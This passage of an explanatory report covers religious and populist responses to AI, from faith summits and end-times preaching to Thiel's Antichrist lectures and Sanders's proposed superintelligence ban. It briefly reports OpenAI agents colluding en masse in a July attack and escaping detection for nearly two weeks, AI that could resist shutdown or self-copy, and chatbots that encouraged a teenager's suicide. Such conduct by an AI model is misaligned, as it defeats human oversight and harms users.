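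The signatories say that people of faith, whom they number at more than six billion, share responsibility for protecting human dignity with companies and governments. Deseret News reports that the religions and organisations represented at the summit have more than two billion members. Few of those people can have known about the statement, let alone agreed to it. The signatories wrote as Jews and Christians, so they cannot claim to represent the world's Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists.

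### What the National Association of Evangelicals did next

The National Association of Evangelicals, Kim's association of some 40 denominations, has given the red line little prominence in its other work. When it described its dealings with Congress in 2025, it listed its opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, its interest in bills on explicit images and children's safety, and a joint letter asking for limits on chatbots that encourage self-harm or addiction. These measures would all protect people from products already on sale, and none concerns an AI system that escapes human control. One reason may be tactical, since Congress already had bills on those subjects before it and a small advocacy team has to focus on existing bills.

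Participants at a second summit, held in Athens in 2026 around the time Leo's encyclical appeared, reaffirmed the five principles. They also launched Moral Compass, a project to bring together religious and technical communities, train leaders and measure how well AI systems reflect religious and ethical values. The National Association of Evangelicals reports a shared vision of a "pro-human AI future" that includes better education and cures for disease, and does not mention superintelligence.

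That summer, Kim argued in a Wall Street Journal essay, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), that a "pro-human worldview" will not emerge spontaneously, and concluded, "We must shape AI before it shapes us." When the association issued a policy statement on AI that autumn, an article in Mint quoted him as saying that the technology was raising "the larger question of what does it mean to be human".

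### Latter-day Saints and the measurement of AI

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a central leadership, so its officials can speak for it in a way that Kim cannot speak for evangelicals. Its main speaker on AI is Elder Gerrit W. Gong, a member of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of its highest governing bodies. In March 2024 the Church adopted principles for its own use of AI, which cover spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability.

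Gong objects on religious grounds that AI "cannot replace revelation or generate truth from God", according to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Latter-day Saints believe that God still speaks to prophets and to ordinary members who pray for guidance, so a member who asks a chatbot for that guidance has gone to the wrong source, however good the answer. Gong also calls AI a potential "tool for good" and wants industry, government, researchers and faith leaders to align its rapid development with lasting moral values.

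His most practical proposal, presented at the Rome summit, is a test of how accurately AI models portray religious faith. Specialists at Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University would put a set of questions to the models and check the answers. Deseret News reports that he told the meeting the effort was "not to bring religion into AI" but to make sure that AI is balanced, honest and respectful. Deaton compared the result to a consumer seal of approval, with grades from A to F. He expected many models to fail at first and hoped that believers would use their power as customers to make companies improve.

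The test addresses a real problem, because many people now ask chatbots about religion. It will be hard to write. For example, Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians but many evangelicals disagree, so the universities would have to decide whether a model should take a side or report the dispute. A good grade also would not show that people can control a model, since it could describe every religion fairly and still resist being shut down.

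### Beyond American Christianity

Leaders of several other faiths have endorsed the Vatican's 2020 Rome Call. Muslim and Jewish representatives signed it in January 2023. Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders signed it in July 2024 in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose because people there know what a powerful technology can do. The setting brought human survival to mind, but the Call's six principles cover the design and use of AI systems and don't mention extinction or superintelligence.

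Muslim scholars have also considered how AI affects religious authority. In August 2025, Dar al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues religious rulings, hosted an international conference in Cairo on training muftis, the scholars who give such rulings, in the age of AI. Believers can now get a ruling from a chatbot in seconds, which raises a concern similar to the Brentwood drafters' worry about sermons.

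Some international Christian bodies are even calmer about AI than the American denominations. The Lausanne Movement, a global evangelical network, concluded in a briefing that "AI is neither savior nor threat in itself", according to Christian Today's *Evangelicals consider AI's role in the Great Commission*. It said AI's value depends on how God's people discern, govern and deploy it. The Brentwood drafters deny, as Pope Francis did, that technology is morally neutral, so they would put less trust in the user.

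In Britain, the minister Chris Goswami founded the AI Christian Partnership, which tested its guidelines in ten churches from four denominations in the spring of 2026. The guidelines let each church use or refuse AI, as long as the church can explain its choice. In Christian Today's *‘We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit’*, Goswami said that the biggest pastoral task of the next two to five years may be supporting people whose jobs AI disrupts. Most religious statements on AI avoid giving such a timeframe. Goswami expects new jobs to replace the old ones eventually, as they did after the industrial revolution.

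### The Christian case for building AI

Many Christians think believers should help build AI. They often argue from Genesis, where God puts humans in charge of the earth and places Adam in a garden to cultivate it. On this reading, invention is part of stewardship, the duty to look after and develop what God has made. The Rome signatories include a "capacity to co-create with the Divine" among the gifts of being made in God's image. The Brentwood drafters thank God for the believers who work in AI and encourage them to treat the job as a way of loving God and their neighbours.

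The argument's moral force comes from the prospect of healing people. Moore and Rodriguez remind Trump that Christians founded the first hospitals and universities in many countries. Torjesen cites the commands to love one's neighbour and to protect "the least of these", and believes that responsible use of AI can help overcome major health and environmental problems. If she is right, delaying AI would also harm people. A patient who dies a year before AI finds a cure has lost as much as someone harmed by a faulty machine, and Christians who campaign for a slower pace should account for such deaths. Jesus's parable of the talents also warns against too much caution, since the master condemns the servant who buried his money for fear of losing it.

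Some investors and founders turn this into a duty to take part. Trae Stephens, a Christian venture capitalist who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, argued in a 2022 essay with Markie Wagner that talented people ought to take on "good quests", difficult projects that improve the world, such as general artificial intelligence. Steele Billings is president of Gloo AI, part of a company that sells technology to churches. He says that Christians should not just watch AI develop, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia* (2026). Tim Estes, who runs the AI company AngelQ and attended the Rome summit, warned, "If we don't get the moral compass set, and set soon, we will lose."

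In *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, Lacey (2026), a Baptist pastor in Brooklyn, argues that Black churches have a further reason to take part because underserved communities often get left behind when technology changes. He wants church leaders to take free AI training and have a say in companies' decisions. He writes his own sermons by hand, then asks ChatGPT where a newcomer to the faith might get lost. One answer made him realize he had assumed everyone knew who the Pharisees were.

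Billings and Estes have a commercial interest in Christians adopting AI. That does not make them wrong, and Lacey's point about exclusion holds regardless of who profits. The argument for taking part is strongest where participants can change the product. Parents and pastors who complain about how a chatbot treats children may well get it changed. They are much less likely to change the pace of a race between rich companies, and by taking part they may only improve the race's reputation.

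Lacey compares AI to the calculator he first used in grade school. The Rome participants rejected comparisons of that kind, arguing that most earlier technologies were more neutral than AI and that AI's designers are not neutral at all. A difference that matters more for human survival is that a calculator remains a calculator, while companies build their most capable AI systems to do many kinds of work with less and less supervision. The skills that would let an AI run a long search for a new drug, such as planning, writing code and correcting its own mistakes, would also make it harder to control if its aims went wrong. The duty to heal therefore supports building medical AI, but how far it supports building more capable general systems depends on whether researchers can get the cures without the autonomy, which engineers can't learn from Genesis.

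## AI in end-times preaching

The Southern Baptist statements assure believers that God rules history, but they don't link AI to any prophecy. Some American preachers do. Philip Anthony Mitchell, an influential pastor in Atlanta, has said that AI will play a central part in the end times, according to Correio Braziliense's *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026). Greg Laurie, a megachurch leader, considers it very possible that AI will be part of the end times.

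### What premillennialists expect

Chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Bible, describes a thousand-year reign of Christ, called the millennium. Christians disagree about when it happens. As Lifeway Research explains, premillennialists believe that Christ will return first and then reign, and they often expect the world to get worse until he comes. Postmillennialists expect the world to improve gradually and Christ to return after the thousand years. Amillennialists take the number figuratively and believe that Christ already reigns in believers' hearts. In Lifeway's 2016 survey of Protestant pastors, 48% were premillennialists, 31% amillennialists and 11% postmillennialists.

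Many premillennialists also expect the rapture and the tribulation. In the rapture, Christ takes true believers up from the earth. In the tribulation, usually said to last seven years, people still on earth suffer disasters and the rule of the Antichrist, a deceiver whom Jesus finally defeats. Believers disagree about the order, but in the most popular American version the rapture comes first, so Christians escape the tribulation.

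Ordinary believers are less systematic than their pastors. Religion in Public (2023), a blog on religion and politics, reports that 44% of American Christians accept a premillennial statement and 29% a postmillennial one, and that many accept both, although they contradict each other. Estimates of how many people think the end is near depend heavily on the question asked. In a March 2020 survey described in Religion in Public's *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020), 35% of adults agreed that we are very likely entering the prophesied end times. In a 2012 survey by another pollster, only 13% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime as Revelation predicts.

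The comparison with AI comes mostly from Revelation 13, which describes two beasts. Readers who treat the chapter as prophecy usually identify the first beast as the Antichrist. The second deceives people into making an image of the first and gives the image breath, so that it "would even speak" and have anyone killed who refuses to worship it. *Beware of Artificial Intelligence in the Church*, a small newsletter from American Faith & Freedom, uses this translation and connects the passage with AI. Later in the chapter, nobody can buy or sell without a mark on the hand or forehead.

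For most of Christian history, an image could have talked only by a miracle, and no empire had enough officials to police every sale. Now chatbots talk and payment systems can refuse customers automatically, so readers who already expect the prophecy in Revelation 13 to come true can see for the first time how it might happen.

Some Christians identify AI as the second beast, and others as the Antichrist. The pastors quoted by Correio Braziliense acknowledge that AI can do good, but warn that the Antichrist may use it to lure people into worshipping him. This fear differs from the fear of losing control of AI, because the prophecy would still come true if the AI obeyed the Antichrist perfectly. In that case, engineers who made AI more controllable would only have made it a more reliable tool for him.

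Many other Christians read Revelation as metaphor, or as a book about Rome's persecution of the early Church. Past claims to have identified the Antichrist should also make people cautious. In Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi*, Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University, recalls that his grandmother believed Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who specialises in AI, told Correio Braziliense that end-times talk flourishes in periods of great change because it lets people feel that their troubles are part of God's plan. People who misread prophecy may still be right to worry about AI.

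### Pastor Hutchinson's sermon

Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached that "AI wants to be God", is 74 and has been preaching for about 50 years. His congregation at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg has about 150 people. He told Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint also published, that his congregants are more anxious about AI than about war or the economy, and that their questions prompted the sermon. He described how powerful AI surveillance would be in the apocalypse of Revelation.

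Hutchinson hopes AI will find cures for diseases, and he doesn't want America to slow down and let China get ahead. But he thinks people could misuse the power they are creating. "I see what it's leading to in the future and that doesn't scare me," he told Higgins. He expects to be taken up in the rapture, but he said it bothers him for the people who "aren't ready" and will have to live through the tribulation.

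Hutchinson's position is consistent, because a person can foresee a catastrophe without wanting to prevent it. A secular researcher who expects AI to kill everyone has reason to want it stopped, but Hutchinson believes that God has foretold the catastrophe and that no law can cancel it. He also expects to be gone before the worst of it. He believes he can still change how many people are saved in time, so he preaches. Warnings from AI companies help him because, he says, people who hear predictions of doom conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

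Hutchinson did not spell out this reasoning, and Trump may have influenced his view of China more than Revelation did. Many Americans with no interest in prophecy also want to win the AI race. His example shows that one person can be alarmed by AI and still support its rapid development, but not how common this combination is or whether theology is responsible for it.

### Research on end-times belief and policy

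Political scientists have tested a similar idea on climate change. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices for later generations. In the 2007 American survey they used, respondents rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that global warming required immediate government action, and said whether they believed Jesus would return to earth someday. According to HuffPost's *Climate Change Study*, 56% of Americans and 75% of Republicans said yes to the second question. Belief in the Second Coming reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that such action was needed by more than 12 percentage points.

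The question about Jesus is a poor measure of end-times belief. Christians have professed in their creeds since antiquity that Christ will come again, so even an amillennialist who expects nothing in particular this century would say yes. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* called the study's conclusion absurd.

The climate question had problems of its own, which Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* sets out. Respondents had to agree at once that warming is a problem, that government should deal with it, that action must be immediate, and that the purpose is to prevent environmental devastation and "catastrophic loss of life". Someone who simply distrusts government would disagree. The essay draws on 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians, most of whom rejected the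 idea that end-times belief excused inaction. They pointed out that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college, and one woman said that "the Bible didn't tell us to be stupid".

The author did find apathy at a small-town Pentecostal church whose pastor preached that the last days had come. One member said she didn't want polar bears to die, but that this was part of the world ending "like it's supposed to". So the effect Barker and Bearce proposed may be real among people who believe the end is close, but weak among the much larger number who believe only that Christ will return.

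All nine focus groups also thought that scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and they rejected the prediction because they believed that the Bible, not science, foretells how the world will end. This objection could matter more for AI than for climate change, because some AI researchers do predict human extinction, while most climate scientists don't. Christians may hear AI-risk warnings as a prophecy that competes with the Bible's, whether or not some critics are right to call AI-risk thinking a religion.

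The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues asked better questions in a newer study, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, based mainly on a survey of 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline or evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. They measured five beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

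The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk. The technological kind included unregulated AI, according to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Participants rated the danger and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. People who thought the end was near saw more danger and were more supportive of extreme action. People who thought God would cause the end were less supportive. Those who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but were also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers.

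A premillennialist like Hutchinson probably believes both that the end is near and that God will bring it about, but in this study those beliefs are linked to opposite attitudes. The finding about nearness counts against the simple theory that people who expect the end stop caring about the future. The finding about God supports the narrower explanation of Hutchinson's view, that people see little point in preventing what God has ordained. Neither finding proves that the belief caused the attitude, because researchers can't randomly assign people's beliefs.

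Neither study shows how premillennialists would respond to an AI bill. In Billet's survey, only about a fifth of the participants read about technological risks, and someone who rejects martial law might still accept compulsory safety tests. The climate result applies even less well to AI, because it depends on harm to later generations. Some AI researchers expect disaster within ten years, which could still concern a believer who discounts harm a century away.

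### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, uses the same prophecies to argue against the people who want to restrain AI. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, organised by the Acts 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) described them in advance as off the record, but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives a fairly sympathetic account of the lectures.

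The Bible says that the Antichrist will take over the whole world, and Thiel asks how one man could do this in a single lifetime. His answer is that the Antichrist will use fear. He "will come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop", Thiel says, and will promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In Thiel's account, people terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept a world government strong enough to stop dangerous science, and the Antichrist will take it over.

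Thiel concludes that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". The people he calls legionnaires of the Antichrist include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Some American evangelicals had already made a similar argument about the climate, warning that global climate initiatives could be a trap set by Satan (Ricker, 2020).

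Thiel doesn't say that AI is safe. In a 2025 interview quoted in d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he said that people who talk about existential risks should also consider the risk of a one-world state. He has a point, because a permanent global tyranny would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. Bostrom had noticed this too, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-edited in 2008, has a chapter on totalitarianism.

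Unlike Hutchinson, Thiel wants his audience to prevent what he warns about. He tells them they have choices to make but offers no formula. He also borrows the katechon, a force that holds back the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, and says the United States is the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. Both men connect Revelation with modern life, but Hutchinson worries about AI surveillance, while Thiel links the mark needed to buy and sell to tax treaties, sanctions and the tracking of payments. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's surveillance technology could serve the Antichrist.

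### Replies to Thiel

Thiel repeated his lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" (Bove 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, compared Thiel's project to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife objected that Paul never explains what the restraining force is. Thiel's choice of America as that force therefore rests on his politics.

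That July, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times and saw the Antichrist's features in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) replies that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents the essay as an attack on regulators of technology and climate. The lectures support that reading of Thiel much better than the essay, which never discusses regulation and mentions AI once, in a list of existential dangers that young people "understand and fear".

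The essay relies on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who brings world peace. But as Lichtenberg points out, he is exposed when an old monk asks what he believes about Christ and he cannot answer. By that test, a ruler who promised unlimited technology could be the Antichrist just as easily as one who promised to restrict it.

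Secular critics mostly accuse Thiel of self-interest, since his Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. Self-interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Thiel also helped create the movement he now denounces. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* notes that he began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005. Yudkowsky answered Thiel on theological grounds. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* quotes his reply to the Washington Post, in which he said he understood that authorities in several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional belief.

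Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from restricting AI to world government. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to halt the race for superintelligence, which is much narrower than stopping all science. Governments have had a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international inspectors, since 1970, and no world government has followed. A ban on superintelligence might need more intrusive inspection, because computer chips have many more everyday uses than enriched uranium. People who favour a ban should explain who would inspect the data centres and what would limit the inspectors' power.

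Invoking the Antichrist makes that discussion harder. If he is expected to sound reasonable and speak of safety, a regulator who does the same becomes more suspect, and nothing she says can remove the suspicion. The idea has also reached more conventional Christian media. Crawford Media Group's *The Anti-Christ in the Digital Age* describes a ruler who promises "global safety from catastrophic risk" and manipulates people through deepfakes and algorithms. It nevertheless supports American leadership in AI development, for fear of what China would do with the technology.

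### Muslim and Orthodox readings

Islamic tradition has its own deceiver of the last days, the Dajjal. When the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported on the American pastors, it called their Antichrist "Deccal", the Turkish form of the name. The pastors were Christians, so the report isn't evidence that Muslim preachers make the same connection with AI. Billet's survey suggests that they would find an audience for it, at least in America, though it didn't measure whether people see AI in prophecy. Muslims there, like evangelicals, scored high on the belief that God will cause the end, and tended to see it as a step towards something better. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that end-of-world beliefs declined with age in most groups but not in these two.

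Paul Kingsnorth, a British writer and convert to Orthodox Christianity, nearly reverses Thiel's argument. His 2025 bestseller *Against the Machine* presents technology, and AI above all, as something like a living force with an agenda hostile to humanity and Christianity, according to Mother Jones (2026), which finds the book entertaining and conspiratorial. Both men fear a world united under an anti-Christian power, but Thiel expects the opponents of technology to build it, while Kingsnorth thinks technology itself is building it. Kingsnorth does not speak for the Orthodox churches.

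## What populist politicians and broadcasters say about AI

Most of the populists who warn about AI fear people like Peter Thiel, who tells his audiences to fear those who would restrain it. In 2025 Steve Bannon told Chung and Steele, in *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, that populism is "the manifestation of the sovereign will of the people" and a focus on the common man and woman. Someone who thinks this way will ask who owns any new technology and who gave them permission to build it. Populists on the right and left both ask this about AI, but some of their fears differ, and they want different laws.

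### Bannon and the War Room

Bannon was a strategist in Trump's first White House and now hosts the podcast War Room. In December 2025 he attacked the commentator Ben Shapiro at AmFest, a conservative conference. A few days later he said in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that the right's quarrels over Israel were "high school cafeteria" noise compared with AI. He called AI "the most important thing that's happening in the history of the homo sapiens" and said, "We are summoning the demon."

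Bannon's description of AI as a demon is weak evidence that he has a theology of AI, because Elon Musk, one of his favourite targets, used the same image in a 2014 talk. In the interview, Bannon went on to ask who controls the country, and whether the "tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal". Self-government is a separate concern from human survival, since an elected government could take AI away from the tech bros and then build a system that it couldn't control either.

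The interviewer, who builds AI writing tools for a living, divides the fight over AI into a "material" side, about water, electricity and jobs, and a "spiritual" side, about whether superintelligence would be a god or an antichrist, whether chatbots are demonic, and whose values they should have. He thinks populists raise the material complaints mainly to weaken the billionaires. That is hard to prove, but he is right that the complaint about water is exaggerated. Bannon talks of data centres draining aquifers, while the estimates in the article put data centres' share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2%, much of it unrelated to AI. A town with a falling water table may still have a real grievance.

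Joe Allen, who covers AI and transhumanism for War Room, predicts in his book *Dark Aeon* that a sufficiently advanced AI would outdo people at persuasion, deception, acquiring resources and military strategy (quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI*, 2025). He argues that AIs allowed to improve their own code could copy themselves and mutate like bacteria, and that once one of them learned a skill, countless others would have it instantly.

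This is close to the secular argument about loss of control, which Allen discussed in 2025 when he interviewed Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, about the risk of extinction. But Allen also casts Musk as a villain. According to Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*, Allen and Bannon attacked Musk in two War Room broadcasts, and Allen described him as a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hidden inside. Salvo lists among Musk's ambitions a god-like AI that will threaten humanity and a brain implant that will protect people from it. Listeners who hear about both may well conclude that Musk is selling the threat as well as the protection against it.

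Other prominent figures on the right have said less about machines taking over. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, found out in June 2025 that a budget bill she had voted for would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. She objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do by then, a cautious argument that doesn't require any belief about extinction. The following month she warned against replacing human jobs on a mass scale to compete with China.

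Glenn Beck also warned in his 2023 book *Dark Future* that automation could disrupt the workforce faster than society could adapt, according to Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* by Donald Kendal, who helped him write the book. Two years later, Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

### Hawley against the transhumanists

On 4 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke about AI at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began with Gilgamesh, the legendary king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Hawley drew the lesson that people are "creatures, not deities" and that their dignity is bound up with their frailty. He thinks Silicon Valley's "tech barons" have not learned this lesson, because they hope AI will free them from the body and from death.

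His argument concerns the worth of ordinary people and their freedom. He says that transhumanists want to overcome common limits and weaknesses, which "means replacing common people". Farmers, builders and assembly-line workers make their living with their bodies, so in his view a future without bodies has no place for them. He also says that every recent invention of the technology companies has transferred power from the public to those companies, and that AI will do so again by putting millions of people out of work. He cites the country's 3.5 million truckers and one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

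The first half depends heavily on Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley takes "a few of us" to mean an elite. But in the same essay Huxley wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley's eugenics gives people good reason to distrust him, but the phrase "a few of us" is poor evidence that he wanted to leave common people behind, and even weaker evidence about people who build AI today. Hawley partly concedes this when he says that AI fulfils transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe".

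Sen. Josh Hawley would reserve most jobs for humans, and let only humans drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or give advice on critical medical treatment. He wants companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and he wants people to be able to sue companies that train AI on their writing. He also calls for technical standards to protect children from chatbots. His office summarized these proposals in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

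Hawley's prepared text does not mention extinction or machines that resist being shut down. But he does ask the government to inspect all the most advanced AI systems, which people worried about loss of control also want. He has since shown more interest in their concerns. In September 2026 he opened an inquiry into the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July, according to Common Dreams' *'Madness and Puerility'*.

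### Miller at the same conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went much further at the same conference. According to Mother Jones, he told Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, that people in the AI industry are "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". He said they explicitly want mass unemployment and plan a communism based on universal basic income. He also said they see humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one.

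The accusations are unfair to many of the people who build AI. An executive who predicts unemployment and suggests that the state pay everyone an income may dread that outcome. When Musk made the bootloader comparison famous in 2014, he said he hoped it wasn't true. Miller's accusations better fit the minority of technologists who say they would welcome machine successors.

Miller's speech shows how someone who fears extinction adapts the message for conservatives. He told the conference that he puts the chance of superintelligence dooming humanity well above 50%. But he said that many people seem unconcerned when he talks about extinction, so he spent most of his time on what would happen if everyone survived. He argued that superintelligence would still ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He called it a false god, although he describes himself as agnostic. The speech is therefore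 better evidence of what he thought religious conservatives would respond to than of what they believe.

He asked for a worldwide end to superintelligence development, enforced by strict regulation and treaties. He also wanted a campaign to treat its developers as traitors to the nation and apostates from the faith. A year later, Trump called people on the other side of the argument "traitors".

### Four kinds of replacement

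All these speakers say that AI will replace people, but they disagree about which part of human life it will take over. They mention work most often. Hawley and Sanders both fear for truckers or factory workers, and both blame the companies. Miller makes the most extreme claim about jobs, that AIs would learn new ones faster than people could retrain. This is his answer to economists, who often respond to fears of automation by saying that new jobs will appear. If he is right, retraining won't help, and the only solutions are to limit the machines or find a new way to pay people.

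Some speakers fear that AI will replace relationships. Hawley cites Meta's internal rules, which permitted its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and the case of a teenager whom ChatGPT encouraged to kill himself. Miller worries about adults who prefer an artificial partner to marriage. Sanders asks what it means for humanity if children get most of their emotional support from a machine. Today's chatbots can already cause these harms without being superintelligent.

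Others think AI will replace citizens' judgment. Kendal, of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the most important choices about the future may soon be "no longer made by people at all". He wants developers to build free speech, due process and privacy into AI systems. His fear resembles Pope Francis's warning about people coming to depend on machines' choices, though Kendal worries more about who picks the machines' values.

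Jeff Dornik, who runs a social media platform called Pickax, turns the same fear into a conspiracy theory. In *Ron Johnson, Nicole Shanahan & Panelists Will Expose Silicon Valley’s Endgame*, he advertised a "Humanity First Summit" for March 2025 and announced Ron Johnson, a sitting Republican senator, as one of the speakers. Dornik writes that technology elites and drug companies are working together to replace "God-given free will with programmable code", and that brain implants will let the powerful rewrite people's thoughts. He gives no evidence for these claims. He uses "existential crisis" to mean the loss of the soul and of freedom, and he was promoting his own platform as a way to resist.

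Only Miller and Allen clearly say that machines could replace humanity. Hawley instead fears a tyranny in which genetically modified "perfect" humans use AI to rule over everyone else.

Talk of replacement has an uglier history on the far right. In the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, named after a book by the French writer Renaud Camus, elites deliberately replace white populations with immigrants. Miller comes closest to linking AI to this theory. He asked an audience that wants strong borders to think of AIs as newcomers who take jobs and won't assimilate. He said people who worry about immigrants out-breeding the native population should wait until they see how quickly AIs can copy themselves. He appealed to a fear he expected his listeners to have, but did not say that anyone was deliberately replacing Americans with immigrants.

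The other speakers don't connect AI to the great replacement. Hawley wants to protect a class rather than a race, and Dornik says that America is under siege "not by foreign invaders" but by an ideology. One professor's analogy isn't enough evidence that the populist fear of AI is a new form of the great replacement theory.

### Sanders on oligarchs and runaway machines

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, worried first about AI's effect on jobs and later also about machines escaping human control. In a CNN interview in December 2025, described in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, he asked whether Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Thiel were staying up at night worrying about working people. He then said that AI running the world, a fear familiar from science fiction, was "not quite so outrageous a concept". In February 2026, after meeting technology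 leaders in California, he told an audience at Stanford that this was the "most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country", according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*.

By September, Sanders was focusing on control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes his demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defined as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Most definitions concern only how capable the system is. Under Sanders's definition, a system that outthinks everyone but reliably obeys its owners might not count, even though an oligarch would want that system most. The bill he was preparing with Representative Greg Casar avoids this gap. Its definition, given in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders's office, also covers systems that only match human abilities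 across a broad range of tasks.

Sen. Bernie Sanders uses oligarchy to explain why control of AI might fail. He argues that a handful of rich, profit-driven men are making a dangerous technology more powerful while admitting that they don't fully understand it, and that the public would be more careful if it had a say. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, cites as support the July attack, in which over a thousand OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. It quotes one agent's message as "We should obey collective" and reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

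The argument is strong on incentives. A company in a race has reasons to skip precautions, and the people who would suffer from an accident don't share in the profits. But ending oligarchy would not necessarily end the danger, because a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of the same system for the same technical reasons, especially if it believed it was racing China. Sanders's ban would apply to everyone, so he doesn't need to claim that oligarchs are the whole problem, though his speeches can give that impression.

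His numbers on jobs are less reliable. Kendal repeats Sanders's warning that AI could displace nearly 100 million American jobs, more than half of the total, within a decade. Sanders's committee staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation AI could do. Bowden cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that estimated AI could replace just over 11% of jobs. Either loss would be a serious shock, but a society could respond to the smaller one with much more ordinary policies.

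Kendal had opposed Sanders for more than a decade, so he was surprised to share nearly all the fears in one of Sanders's newspaper articles. He thought their agreement was a reason for Americans to pay attention. But he noticed that Sanders said Congress must act without saying how, and he suspected they would disagree once Sanders explained.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

Sanders and Bannon both called for curbs on AI when they spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, had issued 33 principles for a "pro-human" movement in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies must answer for what they build.

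The assembly was well timed, because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before and Dario Amodei had just called for a slowdown. The day before the assembly, Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reported that Coxon would take part too. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) also lists religious leaders from various denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The institute's term "pro-human" was broad enough to cover the concerns of both a bereaved parent and a researcher who expects extinction.

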